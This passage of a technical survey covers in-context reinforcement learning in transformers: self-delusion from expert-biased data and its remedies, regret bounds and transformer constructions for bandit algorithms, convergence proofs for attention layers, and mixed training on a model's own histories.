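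This result implies that histories from random play and from Thompson sampling lead to the same ideal predictor. The trained networks may still differ, because the source determines which histories are common in training and therefore which ones the network has to be accurate on.

Compliance can also fail when the context is an excerpt from a longer history. Lee and colleagues list PPO as a compliant source, which is true if the history starts with the agent's first step. But their Dark Room experiment with PPO data used short contexts drawn from 1,000 episodes of training per task. Late in training, the agent walks towards a goal it found many episodes earlier, so its actions reflect knowledge that is missing from the excerpt. The resulting model still performed as well as the original, possibly because a single visit to the goal identifies the task, after which the actions add little information.

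### Better offline, misleading online

Lee and colleagues also broke the condition on purpose by training a second model, DPT-Exp, on five-armed bandits whose histories favoured the best arm. For each history, they drew random pull frequencies and mixed them with a rule that always pulls the best arm, giving that rule a weight between 0.1 and 1. The best arm therefore received about 64% of the pulls on average. In the original model's training data, the favoured arm was chosen at random.

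They then gave both models fixed histories with different shares of expert pulls and asked each to choose one arm. The original model again behaved like Thompson sampling. DPT-Exp behaved like the cautious rule from the earlier comparison, which avoids arms with little data. DPT-Exp did better than the original model on expert-biased histories.

DPT-Exp learned this pessimism rather than having it programmed in. Suppose one arm averages 0.6 over 300 pulls and another averages 0.7 over five. If the recorder had no inside knowledge, the second arm might well be better. But if the recorder tended to pull the best arm, the 300 pulls are evidence for the first. DPT-Exp resembles a cautious rule because it has correctly learned that pull counts carry information in this kind of data.

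The benefit depends on the new histories coming from a similar recorder. When the model collects its own data, a high pull count shows only that the model has chosen the arm often. Lee and colleagues report DPT-Exp's results only for fixed histories, so in their case the theory predicts the online harm, but no reported result confirms it. DPT-Exp had perfect best-action labels, so correcting the labels alone does not remove the problem while the informed actions remain in the context.

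### Remedies and their costs

Ortega and colleagues propose a training scheme called counterfactual teaching:

1. Draw a task and show it to an expert, but not to the model.
2. Let the model predict the expert's next action and draw its own action from that prediction.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done at this point, and use the answer only to compute the model's log loss.
4. Carry out the model's action and add it to the history with its outcome.

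The actions in the history now come from the model, which has seen only the history, so the data are compliant. A model that minimises the loss outputs the expert's action probabilities, averaged over tasks, with past actions treated as interventions. With the 90% expert, after one failed pull of arm 1, the ideal probability of pulling arm 1 next is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. An imitator trained on the expert's own histories gives 0.65.

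This approach requires an expert who knows each task and can answer at every step of the histories the model creates. Recorded demonstrations cannot replace this expert. If the model picks a different action from the one in the record, the record doesn't show what would have followed. Switching to another record that begins with the model's action doesn't work either, even if the dataset contains every possible sequence, because that record may come from a different task. DAgger, an older imitation method, also has an expert label situations that the learner reaches, but it is meant to correct errors on unfamiliar histories. A perfect predictor of the expert would gain little from DAgger and would still suffer from self-delusion.

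Relabelling, as in the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, achieves a similar separation with less interaction, because the expert supplies only the labels. It also requires an uninformed rule to choose the recorded actions, which may be unacceptable with patients or in traffic.

The designer can also record what the expert saw. If the model also has this information when it acts, conditioning on an action and intervening to set it give the same answer. If the information is available only for the training records, the designer can fit the expert's behaviour and the outcomes separately for each task, then average over tasks, weighting each by its posterior probability given only the outcomes. Either way, the designer must know which facts mattered to the expert, and many archives don't include them.

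In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) retrain the model on its own play, which requires no further expert help. They first trained a small transformer on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five varied. The experts knew the full code, so a model of their play would predict success even after guessing the five varying switches. The team measured this error as the KL divergence between the predicted and true probabilities that the lock would open. Retraining on the model's own games, with failures marked, reduced the error from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of games in which the model found the code barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, so retraining corrected its predictions about success without supplying the missing code. The method requires an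 environment in which the model can safely fail.

A different approach hides information from the people who make the records. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people guide a robot arm to insert pegs into matching holes while their screen masked the shape of the hole. The recorded images were unmasked, so the model saw more than the demonstrators had. The table gives success rates on two new shapes after training on a square and a star.

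| What the demonstrators saw | Plus-shaped peg | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate random noise | 96% | 79% |
| Severe random noise | 21% | 54% |
| Hole shape masked | 100% | 96% |

The masked demonstrators had to explore, and the model trained on their demonstrations learned to explore too. These demonstrations took up to 2.8 times as many steps as ordinary ones. In a maze game, however, a model trained on enough ordinary demonstrations to match the total number of steps still performed worse. Choosing what to hide also requires care, because severe noise cut the demonstrators' own success rate to 58%.

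Zisselman and colleagues bound the loss from moving to new tasks by a term that scales with √(I/m), where I is the information about the task that the demonstrator uses and m is the number of demonstrated tasks. Cutting I to a quarter therefore lowers this term as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks. Their experiments support the claim that the actions of someone who already knows the answer are poor training data for learning how to find it. They don't directly test the stronger claim about self-delusion, because the model could see everything the ordinary demonstrators saw.

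Some statistical corrections exist for archives that nobody can record again. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) shows that ordinary model learning gives inconsistent results when an unrecorded context influenced the actions. The paper's correction recovers the expected rewards by using observed variables as proxies for the hidden context, if those proxies are informative enough to satisfy an invertibility condition. It applies to policies based on the current state, so it does not yet show how to train a model that adapts from its history.

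These remedies are needed only when there is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that influences both the actions and the outcomes. Ortega and colleagues add that the error is negligible when the observations are informative enough. If the two arms paid with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, a failed pull of arm 1 would divide the odds of task A by 99. Even with the pull itself counted as evidence, the probability of task A would fall to 0.08.

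### Language models trained on human records

People who write text usually know things that the text does not state, so language models could be prone to self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues argue that a language model should treat the user's words as observations and its own as interventions, a distinction that ordinary training does not make. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". When a person names the author of a paper, the name is good evidence of who wrote it, so the model makes its next predictions as if Maxwell were the author. Douglas and colleagues left tests on full-scale language models to future work.

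Later bandit experiments show the expected kind of behaviour. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Gemma 2 models histories from ten-armed bandits in which one action recurred up to 100 times. The model with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it favoured the best arm it had tried and left others unexplored. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the preference for frequent actions is an artefact of supervised pretraining, and they found that fine-tuning on reward increased exploration. Self-delusion would explain the preference, since people tend to repeat choices that work, but so would a tendency to copy whatever appears often.

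In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tried to isolate why language models repeat failed calls to software tools, using six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. After a call failed and the error message entered the context, the probability of repeating that call, among four candidates, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and attributed 83% of the effect to having the call's text in the context.

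Gumaan interprets this as copying, but self-delusion also predicts that an action's mere presence in the context makes it more likely. Better evidence for copying is that replacing the exact call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. If the model were inferring something from having made the call, the effect should survive a paraphrase that still identifies the call. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model was back in the context that had produced the call. The copying effect was weaker in larger models, so these results may not apply to models much larger than those tested.

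Recent methods for training reasoning models come close to counterfactual teaching. In on-policy self-distillation, a student model writes an answer, and a frozen copy of it that also sees a worked solution supplies the target for each next token. Because the history consists of the student's own words, this avoids self-delusion in the ideal case. But a teacher that has seen the solution has no reason to check a step or express doubt. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that richer hints make a model's reasoning shorter and more confident, and suggests that this may hinder a student that needs to reason under uncertainty. Similarly, Thompson sampling never pulls an arm purely for information, because it averages over experts that each know the task.

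*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, describes attempts to separate a teacher's understanding of the problem from shortcuts specific to the reference answer. One method measures the shortcut with a teacher that sees the answer but not the problem, then removes that part of the signal. Another ignores the teacher wherever its predictions differ too much from the student's. It is also unclear how much of the student's improvement comes from the teacher seeing the solution. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports that, in tests on three sizes of Qwen3, a teacher that reasons at length can improve a student that answers without such reasoning, even when neither has seen a solution.

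## Error bounds and constructions for learned decision algorithms

Best-action training yields posterior sampling only if the model fits its training distribution exactly. Real networks fit it only approximately, and their errors can build up because each action becomes part of the next input. Lin and colleagues (2023, revised May 2024) bound the reward that can be lost to such errors. Their bound assumes that some setting of the weights closely approximates the procedure being learned, so they also construct transformers that run three standard decision algorithms.

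### One framework for three kinds of label

After a context algorithm has acted for T rounds in a random task, an expert labels every round with an action. The expert may know the task and may look at the whole record, including rounds after the one being labelled. The model has only the history so far, h. The best it can do is match the reduced expert, which averages the expert's action probabilities over every task and complete record that could lie behind h:

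reduced(a | h) = E[expert(a | task, full record) | h].

Three training methods differ only in what the expert looks at:

- In algorithm imitation, the expert looks only at h, so the reduced expert is the algorithm itself.
- With best-action labels, the expert looks at the task, and the reduced expert is Thompson sampling.
- With estimated labels, the expert doesn't know the task but estimates the best action from the full record.

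As an example of estimated labels, suppose each record of the two-arm bandit has three pulls, and the expert labels every round with the arm that looks better at the end. After one success on arm 1, the label is arm 1 unless both remaining pulls favor arm 2, which has probability 0.16. The reduced expert plays arm 1 with probability 0.84, slightly more than the 0.80 of Thompson sampling. Longer records shrink this difference. If the expert instead drew the label from the posterior at the end of the record, the probability would be exactly 0.80, because a posterior does not change on average as data arrive. Lin and colleagues prove that estimated labels still lead to Thompson sampling, up to an error that depends on the KL divergence between the label's distribution and the posterior of the best action given the full record.

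### The bound on lost reward

Their Theorem 6 compares the expected total reward of the trained model with that of the reduced expert. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|reward(model) − reward(reduced expert)| ≤ c T² √R × [√(log(N T/δ) / n) + √ε].

The quantities are:

- n, the number of training histories, and T, the number of rounds in each (the horizon);
- N, the covering number, which counts how many distinguishable algorithms the network can represent. It is the size of the smallest finite set of algorithms such that every setting of the weights is within 1/(nT)² of a member, in the log probability of every action after every history. If each of P weights had k distinguishable values, log N would be P log k, so log N grows roughly with the size of the network;
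- ε, the error in approximate realizability. Some setting of the weights must satisfy log E[reduced(a | h) / model(a | h)] ≤ ε in every round, where the average is over training histories and labels;
- R, the distribution ratio, which measures how much the reduced expert's histories differ from the training histories;
- c, an unspecified constant.

The proof has three steps:

1. A standard result on maximum likelihood shows that the model's action probabilities are close to the reduced expert's, on average over the training histories. The squared distance per round is of order log(N T/δ)/n + ε.
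2. The expert's histories have different frequencies from the training histories. Reweighting from one to the other multiplies the root-mean-square error by at most √R.
3. The proof then replaces the expert's actions with the model's, one round at a time. Each replacement can change the reward of every later round, which contributes a factor of T, and there are T replacements.

The factor T² makes the bound very conservative. Suppose the reduced expert chooses between two arms with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the best available model uses 0.75 and 0.25. Then ε is about 0.013, and with R = 1 and ten rounds, the term T²√ε is 11.5. In the two-arm bandit, playing the worse arm 5 percentage points too often lowers expected reward by only 0.03 per round, or 0.3 in total. The bound is much larger because it has to cover problems such as mazes, where one wrong turn can spoil everything that follows.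 A wrong pull in this bandit doesn't harm later choices, because both arms are equally informative.

### The distribution ratio

The ratio averages, over histories that the reduced expert would produce, how much likelier the expert was than the context algorithm to choose the recorded actions:

R = E[ Π_t reduced(a_t | h_t) / context(a_t | h_t) ].

In algorithm imitation, the expert and the context algorithm are the same, so R = 1. Now suppose the expert is deterministic and the context algorithm picks between two arms at random. In each round, the expert chooses its action with probability 1 and the context algorithm chooses the same action with probability 1/2. Each round therefore doubles the ratio, and R = 2^T after T rounds. With ten rounds, R is 1,024, and the designer needs 1,024 times as many histories as in imitation to keep the first error term the same. R also multiplies the realizability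 error, which more data cannot reduce.

Thompson sampling spreads its choices across actions, so its ratio is smaller. In the two-arm bandit, enumerating the possible histories gives a ratio of about 179 for ten rounds of random data. The ratio still grows exponentially because Thompson sampling becomes nearly deterministic once it has identified the task. With best-action labels, R compares the context algorithm with Thompson sampling rather than the optimal policy, because Thompson sampling produces the histories that the trained model will encounter.

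The simplest remedy is to include some histories from the expert, the procedure that the model is learning. If a share s of the training histories come from the expert, every history is at least s times as likely in training as it is under the expert, so R is at most 1/s. With a tenth of the data from the expert, R is at most 10, whatever the horizon. Expert histories are easy to generate in simulations with a known prior, where the designer can run Thompson sampling directly.

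To test the effect of the ratio, Lin and colleagues trained transformers on 200-round, five-armed bandits with payoffs of 0 or 1, using the best action as the label. Thompson sampling generated 0, 10, 50 or 100% of the 100,000 histories, and random play generated the rest. As the theory predicts, a larger mismatch led to higher regret. But even the model trained only on random play imitated Thompson sampling well for about 30 rounds, which is better than the bound predicts.

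The bound is pessimistic here because it assumes the network can err separately on every sequence of actions. A network that has learned to use only the relevant statistics can apply what it learned from one sequence to another. In the two-arm bandit with tasks A and B, the posterior follows the same distribution whichever arms the player pulls. A model that depended on the history only through the posterior would therefore lose nothing by training on random data, although R is 179. With five unrelated arms, the distribution of the statistics depends on how the player chooses. After 200 random pulls, each arm has been pulled about 40 times, give or take 6, while a good learner may have pulled one arm 150 times. Such counts are practically absent from random data, which probably explains why the imitation failed in later rounds.

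### A transformer that runs LinUCB

Realizability requires a network that can carry out the target algorithm. For linear bandits, Lin and colleagues start with LinUCB. It fits the unknown coefficient vector by ridge regression and pulls the arm with the highest value of

⟨ŵ, a⟩ + β √(aᵀ G⁻¹ a), with G = λI + Σ_j a_j a_jᵀ.

Here a is the arm's feature vector, ŵ the ridge estimate, λ the ridge penalty, and β sets the size of the uncertainty bonus. The sum runs over past pulls. The bonus is large for an arm whose features point in a direction that past pulls have rarely covered. The network has to output probabilities, so its target is a softened version that applies softmax to these values divided by a small temperature. The computation has three stages:

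1. The first layers compute ŵ. With the gradient descent of Bai and colleagues, the number of steps grows with the condition number, which can grow in proportion to T here. Lin and colleagues instead use accelerated gradient descent, which takes each step from a point slightly beyond the current estimate, in the direction of its last move. It needs a number of steps proportional to the square root of the condition number. One attention layer with four heads and one feed-forward layer perform each step.
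2. The next layers compute G⁻¹a for every arm. This vector minimises ½xᵀGx − ⟨x, a⟩, so the same method works, with four heads per arm running in parallel.
3. The last layers take the inner products and approximate the square root by a piecewise linear function, which is a sum of ReLU units.

Acceleration greatly reduces the number of layers, but the network is still large. For five features between −1 and 1, 200 rounds, λ = 1, noise of size 1.5 and an error of 0.1, the formulas give about 49,000 layers for the first stage with ordinary gradient descent and about 1,800 with acceleration. These layer counts are sufficient but not necessary to reach that error.

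### Thompson sampling and UCB-VI

For Thompson sampling in linear bandits, the transformer must output the probability that each arm would be best under a coefficient vector drawn from the posterior, rather than draw one vector and pick its best arm. With a normal prior and normal noise of variance r, this posterior is normal with mean μ and covariance rG⁻¹, where λ in G is now the noise variance divided by the prior variance.

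A draw can be written as μ + √r G^(−1/2) z, where z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Arm k beats arm j if

⟨μ, a_k − a_j⟩ + √r ⟨G^(−1/2)(a_k − a_j), z⟩ ≥ 0.

The network therefore needs an inverse matrix square root as well as the ridge estimate. Lin and colleagues approximate the square root with a ratio of polynomials, called a Padé approximation. Further layers use the result to compute G^(−1/2)a_k for each arm, and a feed-forward layer maps these vectors and the estimated payoffs to log probabilities.

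The last mapping is the weak point of the construction. With two arms, the probability is the normal distribution function of a single number, but with more arms it has no general closed formula. Lin and colleagues assume that a two-layer ReLU network of some size can approximate it, and their covering number depends on that size. They also assume that the feature vectors of different arms are always at least a fixed distance apart.

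Their third algorithm, UCB-VI, handles Markov decision processes with S states, A actions, and K episodes of H steps. It estimates transition probabilities from counts, then plans backwards from the last step. The value of an action is the sum of its reward, a bonus that is larger for rarely tried actions, and the expected value of the next state. A transformer with 2H + 8 layers exactly reproduces a softened version of this algorithm.

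The table leaves out constants and logarithms, except in the layer count for UCB-VI and the number of heads for LinUCB. The last column gives the regret of the algorithm itself, and Theorem 6 adds a term for imperfect imitation.

| Algorithm | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | √T | 4A | d√T |
| Thompson sampling | √T | A T^(1/4) | d√T |
| UCB-VI | 2H + 8 | HS²A | H²√(SAK) + H³S²A |

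A transformer that implements UCB-VI needs few layers but must be very wide. The length of the vector at each input position and the number of heads are both on the order of HS²A, which is 5 million for the 10 × 10 Dark Room with five actions and 100 steps.

### How much data the theory asks for

Theorem 9 combines the bound with the LinUCB construction. If LinUCB both acts and labels, R is 1, and the trained model's regret is at most of order

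d√T log T + T² √(log N / n), where log N is at most of order T^3.5 d² A³.

The matching simulation used T = 200, d = 5 and A = 10, which makes log N about 2.8 × 10¹², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Reducing the second term to 200, or one unit of reward per round, would then take about 10¹⁷ histories. Lin and colleagues used 100,000, about a trillion times fewer. Some of the difference comes from rounding up in the theorem, and adding up the dimensions of the construction more carefully lowers the requirement to about 10¹⁵.

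The network they trained was also far smaller than the construction, with 8 layers, 4 heads and vectors of length 32. If its feed-forward layers have the usual GPT-2 width, their general formula for log N gives about 500,000, and the requirement falls to about 20 billion histories. But the construction no longer shows that a network of this size can run LinUCB, so there is no bound on ε. In effect, the theory doesn't cover any network that is both large enough for the construction and small enough to train on a realistic scale.

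In the simulation, the small network's regret over 200 rounds of linear bandits with noise of standard deviation 1.5 was close to LinUCB's and lower than that of Thompson sampling or of always taking the arm with the highest average payoff. Lin and colleagues attribute the small gap with LinUCB to limited network capacity. In support of this, a network that imitated UCB on bandits with only five arms matched UCB's regret perfectly. The comparison with Thompson sampling is less informative because that algorithm used a normal prior centred on zero, while the true coefficients were uniform between 0 and 1.

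A second simulation used best-action labels in the five-armed bandits, with half the histories from random play and half from Thompson sampling. The transformer learned Thompson sampling and had similar regret, so it also did worse than UCB.

In early experiments, the transformers trained by Lin and colleagues did not generalise well when the reward distribution shifted or the number of rounds increased. Theorem 6 does not rule this out, because it covers only tasks from the training distribution. The constructions' guarantees hold for every history within fixed limits on the size of features and rewards, so a network that had learned the LinUCB construction should have kept running LinUCB after a moderate shift in rewards. Its failure to generalise after such a shift suggests that it had learned something that matches LinUCB only on histories like those in training. Failure with more rounds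 is weaker evidence, because the number of layers in the construction depends on the number of rounds, T. The bandit model of Lee and colleagues did generalise to new noise levels, so such failures are not universal.

### When training provably finds the algorithm

Even if suitable weights exist, gradient descent may not reach them. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) proves that gradient descent does reach suitable weights in a much simpler model, one layer of linear attention, where the attention weights are plain inner products with no softmax or ReLU.

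The target is one update of SARSA, an algorithm that estimates how much discounted reward will follow each action in each state. The estimate is ⟨w, φ⟩, where φ is a feature vector for the state and action. After a stretch of n steps, SARSA changes w to

w + (η/n) Σ_i δ_i φ_i, with δ_i = r_i + γ⟨w, φ_i⁺⟩ − ⟨w, φ_i⟩.

Here η is the step size, γ the discount factor, r_i the reward, and φ_i⁺ the features of the next state and action. The temporal-difference error δ_i is the reward plus the discounted next estimate, minus the current estimate. For example, with a single feature that always equals 1, w = 0.4, a reward of 1, γ = 0.5 and η = 0.2, one step gives δ = 0.8 and changes w to 0.56.

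One attention layer can perform this update exactly. The input has a column (φ_i, γφ_i⁺, r_i) for each step and a final column (1, w). One weight matrix turns the final column into (−w, w, 1), whose inner product with a step's column is δ_i. The other matrix multiplies φ_i by η, and attention averages ηδ_iφ_i over the steps. Without ReLU, a single head is enough. With a longer input, the same kind of layer can perform an actor-critic update, which also adjusts a policy's parameters.

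Training minimises the squared distance between the layer's output and the correct SARSA update. The optimum is a curve of equivalent solutions, because multiplying one matrix by a constant and dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged. Liang and Lai prove that if the weights start close enough to this curve, the loss falls exponentially to zero and the weights converge to a point on the curve. The proof treats training as gradient descent with infinitesimal steps on the exact expected loss, and requires the blocks of weights that play no part in the solution to start at zero. It also makes assumptions about the training tasks:

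- Features, rewards and the vectors w are bounded.
- The vectors w vary in every direction.
- The recorded transitions and temporal-difference errors vary enough that an error in either matrix would raise the loss.
- The effects of errors in the two matrices do not cancel.

These conditions make the algorithm identifiable from its examples. If w were zero in every training example, for instance, δ_i would always equal the reward. The layer could then fit its training data perfectly without learning how the next and current estimates enter the update. Liang and Lai estimated the relevant constants by simulation and checked that their training tasks satisfy the conditions.

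The experiments used 5,000 random decision processes with nine states and four actions. The relevant weights started at small random values, presumably outside the neighbourhood that the theorem covers, but still reached the predicted structure, with a cosine similarity of 1.000. On 100 new processes, the trained layer closely tracked both SARSA and actor-critic. The frozen SARSA layer also matched the original algorithm to two decimals on a cliff-walking task unlike those in training, where it found the shortest safe path. This contrasts with the failures that Lin and colleagues observed, and is what one would expect of a network that has learned the algorithm itself.

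The result depends on the network doing only a small part of the work. The network receives the current w and returns a new one. An outside program uses the new w to choose actions, collects the next 20 steps and assembles the next input. The agent therefore stores what it has learned about the task in w, so the network does not have to interpret a growing history. For actor-critic, the input also includes precomputed gradients of the policy. When the layer received the raw policy features instead, it no longer recovered the exact update.

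The theorem does not extend to nonlinear attention. In the experiments, a layer with two ReLU heads matched SARSA, but single-head ReLU and softmax layers did not.

### Softmax attention

In *Beyond Linear Attention*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse the softmax attention that standard transformers use, but for an easier problem. Their model receives a history recorded under a fixed policy and estimates the value of a state, meaning the discounted reward that will follow it. It doesn't choose actions or improve the policy.

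In their construction, each layer updates the estimates v of all states in the history by

v(s) ← v(s) + Σ_k K(s, s_k) [r_k + γv(s_{k+1}) − v(s_k)].

The attention weights K(s, s_k) come from a softmax over the similarity between the features of s and s_k, so they sum to one. If all the weight falls on earlier visits to s, the new estimate is the average of the reward plus the discounted next value over those visits. This is an ordinary step of policy evaluation with estimated transition probabilities. Weight on other states mixes their errors into the estimate for s.

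For the estimates to converge, the history must visit every state, and each state must give more than (1 + γ)/2 of its attention to its own visits. At γ = 0.9, the threshold is 95%. With ten equally common states, the similarity of a state to itself must then exceed its similarity to each of the others by more than 5.1. Under these conditions, the error after L layers is at most

(1 − C)^L × initial error + a term of order 1/√n,

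where n is the length of the history, which must be large enough, and C is the margin above the threshold. At γ = 0.9, C is below 0.05, so the bound needs at least 45 layers to cut the initial error to a tenth. Even with perfectly separated states, each layer multiplies the error by about 0.9, so 22 layers would be necessary in the worst case. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) avoids this dependence on depth. Its linear-attention model generates a sequence of intermediate tokens, each of which carries out one update.

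The softmax model's training loss measures how far the expected temporal-difference update of the network's own weights is from zero, and training does not show the model any correct updates. Xie, Chen and colleagues prove that the loss of their constructed weights approaches zero, its lowest possible value, as the history length, and then the number of layers, goes to infinity. The order matters because the bound contains the term L(2 + γ)^(2L)/n. At γ = 0.9, the numerator is about 1,800 for 3 layers and 10¹⁵ for 15 layers. They do not prove that training reaches these weights, which are one of the global minimisers.

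In their experiments, a three-layer network with shared weights was trained on 3,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem for value estimation. At the checkpoint that best matched the construction, attention between features was sharply concentrated on identical states, and the weights on the reward, the next value and the current value had the signs of a temporal-difference error. These signs began to appear only after attention had become fairly concentrated, which suggests that separating states matters for learning as well as for convergence. The team had fixed some weights at zero to keep the network from overwriting features and rewards, so the structure emerged within a restricted set of networks.

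## Training a decision model on its own histories

A model trained on histories generated by one decision rule sees different histories once it chooses the actions itself. Lin and colleagues' distribution ratio measures this mismatch, which is smaller when the training histories come from the procedure being learned. But running that procedure may require an exact posterior at every round, which often takes too much computation. In *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead use the partly trained model to generate the extra training histories.

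In each task, an action affects the current reward but not the next situation. One task is a bandit with 20 arms, and another is a linear bandit whose actions are the points of a disc. In dynamic pricing, a seller sees market conditions, sets a price and observes noisy demand. In the newsvendor problem, a shop orders stock before it knows demand, and pays for both leftovers and missed sales. A simulator can compute the best action in each task, so these actions serve as the training labels, as in the Decision-Pretrained Transformer.

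### Two losses and a moving target

Let M be the model, f the rule that acts in the training histories, ℓ the loss on one prediction and a*_t the best action in round t. Training minimises the first of these quantities, but the designer cares about the second:

- training loss: L_f(M) = E[Σ_t ℓ(M(h_t), a*_t)], with histories h_t generated by f;
- loss in use: L(M) = E[Σ_t ℓ(M(h_t), a*_t)], with histories h_t generated by M.

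The model M's loss in use depends on both its predictions and the data it generates. The designer cannot collect the right histories before training because they depend on the trained weights.

Training a decision model on its own histories is a case of performative prediction, where using a model changes the data it has to predict, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers onto another road. The obvious remedy is to retrain repeatedly on the new data. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), this converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction) and the data shift little when the weights change. *Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that convergence can fail without strong convexity, however weakly the data respond to the model. A transformer's loss is not convex in its weights, so the survey's result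 does not guarantee that retraining one will converge.

Wang and colleagues argue that retraining is still stable if the network is rich enough and the data are unlimited, because every source of histories then has the same ideal predictor. They saw no instability in their experiments. But their argument, like the similar result of Lee and colleagues, requires compliant data, and the fixed rule in these experiments violates that condition.

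### Mixed training

Training runs for 130 iterations:

1. For the first 50, the model trains on histories from a pool of a million that the fixed rule generated.
2. In each later iteration, the current model acts in newly drawn tasks, and the simulator labels every round with the best action.
3. The model trains on a mixture of 640 of its own histories and 320 from the pool, and the updated model generates the next batch.

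Although the model's own histories number only about 51,000, training on them led to considerably lower regret on new tasks in pricing, linear bandits and stock ordering than training on the pool throughout. The same approach also lowered regret on the 20-armed bandit with the Decision-Pretrained Transformer's architecture. Results on that bandit were similar when 10, 33 or 66% of the data came from the fixed rule, but worse when 90% did.

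Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to training on histories that resemble those the model sees in use. Another explanation is that the fixed rule's actions reveal the best action. The rule plays the best action plus random noise that becomes rarer over the rounds, and by round 100 it plays the exact best action 80% of the time. A model can learn to infer the best action from the recorded actions, which can lead to self-delusion.

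In the two-arm bandit, how much mixing helps depends on the recorder's share of the histories. When every history came from the recorder who picks the better arm 90% of the time, one failed pull of arm 1 led the ideal model to give task A a probability of 0.69 instead of 0.20. If the model supplies some of the histories, and its first pull is equally likely to be either arm, this probability falls. It drops to 0.30 when the recorder supplies a third of the histories, but only to 0.61 when the recorder supplies 90%. This is consistent with the poor result with 90% fixed-rule data.

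The stock-ordering task offers further evidence for a leak. In the version tested, the shop sees the full demand whatever it orders, so its orders cannot make the outcomes more informative. The two kinds of history differ only in the recorded orders, yet mixing them still helped. Unfamiliar orders might have confused the network, but the fixed rule's orders also reveal the ordering formula almost exactly. Training only on histories from an uninformed rule would separate these two explanations. Wang and colleagues tried UCB as the fixed rule in the bandit task and found similar final performance, which suggests that mixed training removes most of the harm there.

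### What the guarantee covers

Their Proposition 3.2 bounds the loss in use. Let n be the number of training histories, T their length, κ the share from the fixed rule, and M′ the earlier model that generated the rest. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out constants,

L(M) ≤ training loss + √(C/(nT)) + T[κ W(f, M) + (1 − κ) W(M′, M)] + √(log(1/δ)/(nT)).

C measures the complexity of the network class. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that examples from one distribution must be moved to turn it into the other. As training settles, M′ and M become similar, so the second distance shrinks but the first does not, and the bound favours κ = 0. The team keeps some fixed-rule data because generating histories with the model is slow.

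The bound requires a loss that is bounded and changes smoothly with the history, and the smoothness constant multiplies both distances. Wang and colleagues admit that this constant may be very large for a transformer and offer the result as an illustration. Log loss, which they use for bandits, is also unbounded unless the model's probabilities stay away from zero. The proof treats the nT predictions as independent, although the T predictions in one history concern the same task, so it would be safer to use n in place of nT.

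Mixed training remains unusual for models that learn in context. According to *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), supervised pretraining is usually offline and uses data from existing algorithms. The closest recent parallel is *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), which studies language-model agents. A teacher and a student both act in its training histories, and the teacher labels every state they reach. *Accelerating Transformers in Online RL* (2025) also trains a transformer on another policy's data before it collects its own, but for ordinary reinforcement learning in robotics.

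### How the loss selects a summary of the posterior

When many tasks are possible, the ideal model must reduce its posterior over which action is best to a single output. For example, the best price might be 1, 2 or 6, with posterior probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Loss | Ideal output | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Probability of each action being best | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Squared error | Posterior mean of the best action | 2.8 |
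| Absolute error | Posterior median of the best action | 2 |

Log loss, the familiar case, yields posterior sampling if the model samples from its output. Squared error yields the posterior mean of the best actions, which follows from setting the derivative of Σ_τ p(τ | h)(a − a*_τ)² with respect to a to zero. Absolute error yields the median. Raising a slightly moves it closer to every best action above it and farther from every one below, and these effects balance when half the probability lies on each side. If actions are vectors, the median is taken separately for each coordinate.

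Wang and colleagues used log loss for the 20-armed bandit, squared error for pricing, and absolute error for linear bandits and stock ordering. They chose these losses so that regret is at most a constant times the prediction loss. In a bandit, if a model assigns probability p to the best arm, its expected regret is at most the largest payoff gap times 1 − p. This is no more than the gap times −log p, which is the log loss.

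When only a few tasks were possible, the team could compute the ideal outputs. In pricing and stock ordering, the network's actions stayed close to the posterior mean and median, but deviated more when there were more possible tasks. The bandit results fit this pattern less well, because the network acted more greedily than posterior sampling and had lower regret, whereas an exact copy that sampled its actions would have had the same regret. In linear bandits, the network beat posterior averaging, but posterior averaging is not the ideal for a network trained on absolute error.

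### When averaging the best actions stops learning

A model trained to predict the best action can choose a poor one, even when its prediction minimizes expected error. In the paper's pricing example, expected demand at price p is 2 − p in one task and 0.8 − 0.2p in the other, with equal prior probability. The best prices are 1 and 2 respectively, so under squared error the ideal model charges 1.5. At that price, both tasks have expected demand of 0.5 and the same noise, so the model can't use sales to tell them apart. The posterior probability of each task stays at one half, and the model keeps charging 1.5 indefinitely. It loses 0.25 in expected revenue per round in the first task and 0.05 in the second. Posterior sampling would charge 1 or 2, where expected demand differs by 0.4 between the tasks, and would learn from sales which task it faces.

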